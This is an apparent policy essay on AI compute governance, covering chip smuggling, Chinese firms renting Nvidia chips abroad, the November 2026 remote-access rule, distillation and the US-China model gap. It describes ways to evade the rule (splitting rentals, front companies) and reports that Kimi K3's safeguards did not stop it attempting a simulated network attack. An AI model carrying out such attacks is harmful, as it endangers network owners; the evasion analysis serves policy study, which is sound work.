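Chip smuggling is hard to stop partly because the chips are worth a great deal for their size. An eight-chip Nvidia server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 2,000 or so servers in the spring 2025 shipments would have weighed around 260 tonnes, or about three loads for a large cargo plane. A crate of servers also does not stand out at a port, and smuggled chips work as well as legally bought ones, at least until they need repairs.

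But the biggest known cases did not depend on hiding small crates. Company-1 allegedly bought about 80,000 chips openly, in its own name, from a manufacturer that recorded every sale. If half of them were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, running them would have taken nearly 140 megawatts of IT power, in one or more data centres. Data centres a tenth of that size are reliably visible in satellite images. The buyer could fake a lease and fill a warehouse with dummies, but it could not easily have faked the substations and cooling equipment. Anyone who had asked for the data centre's address and checked a recent satellite image would have had good reason to stop the sales.

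In those cases the chips were detectable and countable, but nobody with the power to refuse the sale made the right check in time. American law made this worse by letting any company with a Singapore address buy without a licence. Both problems are fixable, so the case for regulating compute is stronger than it would be if the chips had been untraceable.

Even if checks improved, smugglers would have a lot of money to spend on defeating them. If they resold $2.5 billion of servers at one and a half times the purchase price, they would make $1.25 billion before expenses, more than six times BIS's 2025 budget. They could use that money to buy many false documents and bribe many auditors.

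Smugglers could also switch to smaller orders, which attract less attention and don't suggest that the buyer is building a large data centre. Moving 80,000 chips in lots of 50 would take 1,600 shipments. If officials had a 1% chance of catching each one, they would be almost certain to catch at least one, and the resulting arrests might expose the whole network. On average, though, they would seize only 16 shipments, and 79,200 of the chips would get through.

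## Using restricted chips through the cloud

A customer who rents chips in another country only has to send data across the border, so there is no need to smuggle the chips. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that American law barred from buying an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia and use it from an office in Beijing.

Customers could use restricted chips through the cloud because export rules govern the movement of goods, software and technology. When a customer logs in to a distant server, the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US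 Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the fund manager Stephen Wu gives the example of Nvidia chips in Johor operating "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

The law thus treated owners and renters very differently. Since October 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary had needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, the only condition was that a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) restated the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, but said the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

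### Chinese developers in foreign data centres

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of AI training data. They reportedly rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre to process the data. According to Asia Times, the newspaper said this did not appear to break any law. If each server held eight H100s, the engineers rented about 2,400 chips.

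Larger companies have used the same route. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, finds that Alibaba and TikTok's creator, ByteDance, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. In summer 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips overseas.

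Much of this evidence comes from officials and press reports, because cloud companies rarely publish their contracts. A broader *New York Times* analysis, cited in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026), found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This is a count of buildings, so it doesn't show how many of the chips Chinese customers use.

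In November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably also rent chips inside the United States, but it has much less information about this. It suggests that they prefer third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

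### How much they rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips and well above Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000.

The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through the main American cloud providers. The estimate starts with Epoch AI's data, in which these providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and then allows for the chips that American AI labs rent.

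The true figure is probably much closer to the lower limit. Nine million would be 45% of the world's AI compute and more than three times the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies both have and need.

Cloud providers could use their own invoices to narrow the range. According to the post, no provider is known to publish this figure or give it to the US government. Rented compute is therefore easy for the provider to quantify but very hard for anyone else.

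### The limit of 12 million TPP

The November 2026 rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It controls the supply of chips to data centres. As Morrison Foerster explains, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be in any foreign country.

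Compute is significant if its TPP adds up to more than 12,000,000. For H100s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The number is lower for faster chips and higher for slower ones.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 (each chip) | 60,000 | 200 |

If the engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur had rented 2,400 H100s, they would have had more than three times the limit of 758. A customer with 758 H100s could still repeat the whole of DeepSeek V3's training in about five months, since DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the same customer would take nearly 13 months to reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach the American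 threshold of 10²⁶. The limit therefore allows customers to train modest models but not to compete with frontier developers.

The rule blocks some obvious ways around the limit. It counts compute across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to work as one. It also covers later changes of use. If a data centre buys chips to serve a Thai bank and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the control applies at that point, even if the chips have changed hands since the original export. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips into a foreign-made server. US export law often ignores a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but this rule does not.

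### Existing services, exceptions and disputes

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to these customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day allowance covers some shipments that were already on their way.

Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. This could matter a great deal to Alibaba and ByteDance. The exemption for companies headquartered in America applies to the separate licence requirement for five countries. An American provider may therefore be exempt from that requirement when it imports chips into Malaysia, but still need a licence because of its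 Chinese customers.

The most disputed part of the rule is its assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". Operators can point out that BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and that its May 2026 guidance included no instruction to stop.

It is also unclear how much force the 90-day deadline has, since the penalty in the text is a threat to future supplies. A provider that plans to buy new chips every year has to take this seriously, but one content with its current chips may not. Morrison Foerster also questions how the deadline fits with the exemption for recommendation systems, and identifies the size of the limit and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for companies to comment on. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still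 change these details.

### Splitting up a large order

A Chinese developer that wants 3,000 H100s, about four times the limit, could open five accounts at one data centre, each for 600 chips and in the name of a different foreign subsidiary. This should fail if the provider checks ownership, because all five subsidiaries have the same Chinese parent.

The limit is less certain for unrelated customers. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on compute provided to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests that a data centre has to add up the compute it provides to all of them. Wiley describes compute provided to "an entity", which could mean that each customer has its own limit. A data centre with 100 unrelated Chinese customers could rent them 758 H100s in total on the first reading and 75,800 on the second. The difference in wording may not be deliberate, but a provider would need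 to know which reading BIS will enforce.

A hidden owner is harder to deal with. A company in Singapore with no visible Chinese parent could rent 3,000 chips and let a Chinese developer use them. The rule would still cover this arrangement because it applies to compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, but a supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the arrangement. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, but a supplier may still fail to spot a well-disguised front company.

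Now suppose the developer rents 600 chips from each of five unrelated providers, so that none of them exceeds the limit. If the developer connects the five clusters using a training method that needs little communication between sites, each provider sees only its own part. The rule's definition of linked data centres includes "digital links", but it describes facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. It is unclear whether a customer's own connection would count, and the providers might not know about it.

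At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 8,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. It could rent them from 11 providers without exceeding the limit at any of them, although slow connections between the sites would waste some of the computation. A regulator that received all 11 customer lists could spot the pattern, which no single provider could see.

Splitting rentals across data centres works much less well for a whole industry. Chinese companies would need more than 1,350 separate data centres to rent the 1,026,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's central estimate in lots of 758. A few developers could probably get around the limit this way, but Chinese companies as a whole could not easily keep all the compute they now rent.

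### Checking who the customer is

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities before opening accounts, a practice called "know your customer". A cloud provider can do much the same by checking a company's registration, finding out who owns it, and comparing the owners with official lists. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace ownership to the ultimate beneficial owner, meaning whoever really controls the company. The November rule requires checks on "any direct or indirect ownership or control", according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

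ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the listed countries must also identify their end users. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports to China had already imposed a narrower version of this duty. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located, or have parent companies, in China or seven other places. Exporters must also confirm that the cloud provider verifies its customers and restricts transfers of model weights.

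Neither rule is a general reporting system for the cloud. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs. Two years later, ChinaTalk was still calling for a know-your-customer scheme, arguing that without one the US government cannot know how China uses rented compute.

### What a provider can observe

A provider can use its billing records to add up the TPP that each customer rents, without looking at any of the customer's data. It can also see who paid. The IP addresses used to log in may show that the users are in China, although users can disguise their location by connecting through a server in another country.

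Billing records also show a weakness in measuring capacity alone. If the limit applies to the chips available at any one moment, a Chinese customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second customer gets more than 120 times as much computation.

Providers usually know little about what a customer is computing. Many rent out whole servers and do not inspect the programs on them. An H100 can encrypt the data it is working on, so even the server's owner cannot read it. The provider can still measure power use and network traffic, which may indicate whether the customer is training a model.

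This hardly matters for the 12 million TPP limit, which depends on the number and type of chips, but it matters much more for the exemption. ByteDance could rent 5,000 chips for TikTok's recommendation system and use some of them to train a language model. Both jobs involve training neural networks, so a provider that relied on the customer's description could easily be wrong.

Providers also have a financial reason not to scrutinize lucrative customers. Chip suppliers can put pressure on providers, as Nvidia reportedly did shortly before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of at least 51% non-Chinese use. If the quota applied to chips, a partner with 20,000 H100s could still have rented 9,800 to Chinese customers, about 13 times the new limit.

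### Is the cloud a gap or a point of control?

Critics of cloud access see it as a large loophole in the export controls. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to extend the controls to remote access, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. The House has passed the bill. The estimates support Lawler's concern. Chinese companies probably obtain more compute by renting chips than by smuggling them, and until November 2026 they could rent without false documents or front companies.

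On the other view, renting gives a government more control than selling. A provider can close an account in minutes, but nobody can remotely switch off an ordinary H100 in Shenzhen. A customer who loses access after 90 days has had about a twentieth of the computation that a buyer gets from keeping the same chip for five years. The provider is also outside China, has records that a regulator can demand, and usually wants to buy more chips.

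Events around the November rule suggest that this pressure is real. Days before it appeared, Chinese companies were rushing to rent capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that by 1 December Nvidia had told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments. The suspension limits the growth of the region's data centres, but it does not stop Chinese customers from using the chips already there.

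Closing an account cannot undo a finished training run. Stored at 8 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Engineers could carry such a model home as easily as they brought the training data. A provider therefore has to identify a forbidden customer before training ends, and training on a large cluster may take only a few weeks.

Tighter limits could also push some customers towards chips that are harder to monitor. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million as overseas rentals became harder to get, though other causes may have contributed. Higher prices give smugglers more reason to take risks.

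The second view is more convincing where providers must verify their customers and report large rentals. A government could then let a company use chips under certain conditions and cut off its access if it broke those conditions, which the government cannot do once chips have been sold. Without these requirements, a restricted company can get much of the benefit of owning chips by renting them, and the government will have little idea that this is happening.

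The November rule may not cover data centres in the United States, where the government could monitor customers most easily. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A data centre in Virginia that buys its chips from an American supplier involves none of these, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent those chips without triggering the new licence requirement.

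## Whether control of compute controls AI capability

Keeping chips away from a developer is useful only if the developer then builds weaker AI or can use less of it. Premise 5 of the argument for regulating compute is that advanced AI capability depends on compute. This premise is well supported for the most capable models at any given time, but much weaker for a particular capability a few years after someone first achieves it.

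### Why more compute gives better AI

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. Developers call its average error the loss. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises:

Loss ≈ constant × (training compute)^−0.05

With this exponent, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Later studies fitted somewhat different curves but still found a smooth relationship. A developer can therefore measure it on small training runs and forecast the result of a large run before paying for it.

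*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says this predictability makes compute a reasonable proxy for capability. But the curve predicts the loss, and a regulator can't tell from a lower loss whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes training thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may be high-risk, and notes the objection that scaling laws are only empirical observations.

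Developers have kept relying on more compute to make their models more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's.

Compute has uses besides longer training. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, a finished model often gives better answers if it can reason for longer, and every extra user takes up chip time. These uses compete for chips. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is the reinforcement learning and other tuning that follow the main training on text. Epoch AI thought the decrease would probably not continue with GPT-6.

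### First, at all, or at scale

The claim that compute controls capability can mean three things, and a policy may depend on only one of them.

| What compute might limit | A policy that depends on it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Who reaches a capability first | Export controls meant to preserve a lead | A rival's more efficient method |
| Who can reach it at all | A treaty meant to keep a dangerous capability from everyone | Better algorithms, copying, released or stolen weights |
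| Who can use it at scale | Limits on a rival's economic or military use of AI | Much cheaper inference |

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025), by Lennart Heim, who also co-wrote the 2024 framework, predicted that the best Chinese models would match the best American ones during 2025, but argued that the United States would still benefit from having far more chips. Chinese models had not quite caught up by December 2025. In Epoch AI's data for that month, the best American model scored 154 on a combined index of many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model scored 145.

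### Better algorithms

Developers keep getting the same results from less compute by improving network design, training methods and data. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts it at about 1.6 times a year, but holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what developers improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a common estimate of three times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

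In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This method may count gains from copying stronger models as algorithmic progress.

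Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute can do something dangerous, and then leaves it unchanged for three years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, the same result will then take:

10²⁶ ÷ *g*³

At the start, a 90-day run needs about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. The table shows what it would need three years later.

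| Estimate | Yearly factor | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7,900 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10²³ | 33 |
| MIRI | 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | Less than one |

Even at three times a year, the developer could use a site that draws less than 2 MW, which satellites would probably miss. The last row is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend the highest estimate over several years. Ho has similar doubts about his own best guess of ten times a year. At that rate, developers would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explains much of the difference.

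A good argument for the importance of compute is that the largest gains in algorithmic efficiency help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes of this kind. One was the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which processes many tokens in parallel. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI reports that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

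If this pattern holds for large models, a developer with few chips gains less from a new method than a developer with many, so algorithmic progress doesn't remove the leader's advantage. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

Limits on chips can still buy time. If a group has access to only 1/*k* of the compute that the leader used, and its supply never grows, the delay before it can match the leader's result is:

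Delay in years = log *k* ÷ log *g*

A group with a hundredth of the compute would have to wait about four years if efficiency improved threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and 13 months at sixtyfold. Defenders could use that time to fix software or stockpile vaccines. The delay might shrink if AI systems took over algorithmic research, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says could happen relatively early.

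### Thresholds as a proxy for risk

European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but this threshold has already become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the threshold, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of it. The presumption therefore covers GPT-4 but not Kimi K2 Thinking, even though GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145. That difference of 19 points is more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points.

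Regulators could lower the threshold each year. Lowering it from 10²⁶ to 3.7 × 10²⁴, the figure from the three-times-a-year example, would cover Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But the developers had released the weights of all four models by the end of 2025, so new duties would come too late to stop them from spreading.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how different companies' models compare in capability. xAI trained Grok 3 with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 90 times as much as DeepSeek used for R1, yet both score about 139 on the index. R1 probably matched Grok 3 because DeepSeek trained it to reason at length before answering, which moves some computation from training to inference.

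Training thresholds still leave out inference, as *Beyond Training* (2026) confirmed. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord notes that many techniques for improving results with extra inference stopped helping past a certain point, but developers were quickly raising that limit. As a possible fix, he suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. R1 would be above the lower threshold.

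Long reasoning still takes chips, so it is a bigger problem for training thresholds than for premise 5. A government that limits a company's supply of chips also limits how long the company's models can reason and for how many users.

### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by distilling someone else's model. The strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and the developer trains a weaker "student" model on the results. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% of the compute.

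In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China rejected the accusation the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

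Officials and developers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, a US official says Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Washington wants to justify restrictions and Chinese companies want credit for their own work.

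Distillation appears to supplement ordinary training rather than replace it, judging by the amount of data involved. Lawfare reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs had 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer would still have to carry out nearly all of the main training run.

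But a small amount of good data can matter a lot in post-training. Reuters describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Chinese developer can reuse an answer that the American model took a long time to work out as often as it likes.

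Distillation therefore helps followers more than leaders. Someone has to use the compute to build the teacher, and the student usually remains weaker. White House adviser Michael Kratsios made the same point in an April memo, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Chip controls can do little to prevent distillation, because the student's developer needs only an account with the teacher's provider. The provider could check its customers more carefully, but some would still get through under false names.

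### Small specialised models

Some dangerous tools never needed much compute. In a test described in 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reversed the scoring of a model that searched for new medicines so that it favoured toxic molecules. The model generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, in less than six hours on one of the company's servers.

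The Biden administration tried to account for such models in Executive Order 14110, which set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. But 100 H100s could perform that many operations in about a month at 40% utilisation, and they would fit in a shipping container. A company that ignored the law could therefore easily hide such a run.

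To turn a list of toxic molecules into a weapon, someone still has to obtain the ingredients and make the substance without being killed or caught. Controls on chemicals, DNA synthesis and laboratories therefore protect better against specialised models than controls on chips do. Compute controls remain more relevant to large general-purpose models that could guide an unskilled person through the whole process.

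### Released and stolen models

Training Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, took a large cluster, but running it does not. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Five servers with eight chips each would hold the weights and leave some room for the model's working data. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, those 40 chips would cost a little over $1 million. At 4 bits per parameter, three servers would be enough.

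K3 is an open-weight model, so others can download its weights from Moonshot. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network should be harder to break into.

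Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026. Anyone who can afford a few servers can therefore run something close to what the leading companies offered a few months earlier. Someone who stole a leading company's weights could run its model without that delay.

Serving many people takes much more compute. If each five-server copy of K3 could handle 100 users at once, a million simultaneous users would need 10,000 copies and 400,000 H100s, almost as much compute as all of China's legal chip imports in ChinaTalk's count. This limit also loosens over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about three.

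A government that wants to keep a capability from spreading must therefore control chips and also secure the model weights or restrict their release. Limits on chips remain useful against a rival that wants to use AI throughout its economy, even after it has a good model.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

China is the best available test of premise 5 because the United States has restricted China's chip supply since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

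The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the lag was about two months. CAISI's figure is probably the better guide, because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which are harder to train for. As a US agency, however, CAISI may be biased.

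The gap looked smaller after K3 appeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until June, in a public comparison of text answers. *Chinese AI Close on America's Heels* (Park, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reported that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, came fourth in an October ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3 points behind the best American model. The gap is larger in the cyber tests. On 41 tasks involving real software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average.

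A rough calculation shows how large a gap one might expect from compute alone. Researchers multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Suppose Chinese developers have an eighth of the American compute and know the same methods. Their lag would be:

log 8 ÷ log 15 ≈ 0.77 years, or about nine months

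With a fifth of the compute, which is roughly China's share relative to the US if rented chips count, the lag would be about seven months. Both results are close to the measured gap, but this is weak evidence because the calculation depends on uncertain assumptions. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the predicted lag would be only five to six months. The calculation also assumes that each country's largest training runs are proportional to its total stock of chips.

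Even if the calculation were right, it would not isolate the effect of the export controls, because Chinese companies also have less money. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports an estimate by Rhodium Group, a research firm, that China's AI build-out is 15% to 20% the size of America's. At equal chip prices, that gap in spending could by itself account for most of the difference in compute. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run.

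But the controls may be partly responsible for the low spending. A company that can't buy the chips it wants has less to spend money on and can serve fewer paying customers. Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report together. A shortage of compute would hold revenue down, but so would lower prices.

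If Chinese developers caught up partly by distilling American models, the measured gap instead understates how much they would lose from having fewer chips if they could not copy. They have also had smuggled and rented chips throughout the controls, so nobody has observed what they would have achieved without those chips, or with unlimited legal ones.

The test does rule out the strongest version of premise 5, that a large shortage of chips keeps a capable country from building advanced AI at all. A country with perhaps an eighth of its rival's compute has stayed within months of the frontier. Compute may still decide who reaches the frontier first, since every model at the top of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 was American.

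### How far the comparison with uranium holds

AI chips and uranium are both scarce physical inputs that few organisations can produce, but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is far more stable than the amount of compute needed for a given AI capability. The International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Better designs can reduce the amount somewhat, but physics sets a limit. One common estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If the uranium requirement fell at that rate, it would drop below one kilogram within three years.

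The cost of training falls even faster because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. Together with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.7 million in three years. To keep the same capability under control, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, or monitor far more compute from the start than anyone yet needs for that capability.

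Inspectors can also tell most reactor fuel from bomb material by its enrichment, which is usually below 5% for power reactors and around 90% for weapons. AI chips have no such marker, since the same H100 can run a chatbot or help train a model that designs toxins.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in that they become outdated sooner. Highly enriched uranium remains usable for centuries, whereas a cluster built in 2022 is already small by current standards. Anyone who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new chips, so a government that missed one purchase can try to block the next. This helps it slow a rival that wants the best models every year, but not a group that wants one older capability and already has enough chips for it.

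## The costs of control and who bears them

Chip controls can slow a rival or delay a dangerous capability and still be bad policy if their costs exceed their benefits. Premise 6 of the argument for regulating compute is that the benefits are greater. Most of the costs fall on people who have done nothing dangerous, such as cloud customers whose records go to a regulator and Malaysian developers whose loans have stalled because the US government wants to keep chips from China.

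### What monitoring gives away

A regulator that wants to know who is training large models has to collect information about who uses chips. People now do so much on computers that Sastry and colleagues think any monitoring of computation could reveal private information. The risk to individuals is small if a rule covers only very large customers. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers who bought enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues say that much compute would cost at least $100 million, but at their assumed 30% utilisation and $5.60 per H100-hour, it would cost more than $500 million.

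The November 2026 limit on renting to Chinese companies is far lower, at 758 H100s. Renting that many at the same price costs about $100,000 a day, which a start-up could afford for a week or two. The limit applies only to companies from China and other listed countries, but a data centre has to check who owns every customer to know which ones the limit covers.

Companies have more to lose than individuals. AI developers keep their training compute secret, partly because a competitor could use the figure to work out how much it must spend to catch up. If a regulator gathered these figures from every leading developer, its records would be what Sastry and colleagues call "a uniquely attractive target" for espionage. The regulator's staff might also leave to work for a company they had supervised. A leak could speed up the race between developers that the regulator was trying to slow.

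An obvious response is to collect less data. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) suggests that software on the chip should record only whether a training run has passed a threshold, or take snapshots of the model's weights, and should never collect the training data. The threshold check is a good idea, but taking snapshots is a bad one because the weights are the most valuable thing a developer owns. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights could be recorded instead. It would let an inspector confirm later which model the chips had trained, and would be useless to a thief.

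### Who gains power

Officials who decide which companies get compute have power over every business that needs it. Sastry and colleagues warn that large companies may capture the regulator, and that governments have often used centralised power to suppress dissent and entrench inequality. If the chips had a remote off-switch, hackers or even an AI system might get control of it.

These worries have some basis in recent American policy. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add any country to the five that need licences, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Its exemption for American-owned companies also strengthens Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already dominate the cloud business outside China.

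Defenders of regulation can answer that power over who gets chips is already concentrated. Nvidia recently suspended shipments to its partners in South-East Asia, and no law required it to give them a hearing. A public authority with written criteria and a right of appeal might treat buyers more fairly.

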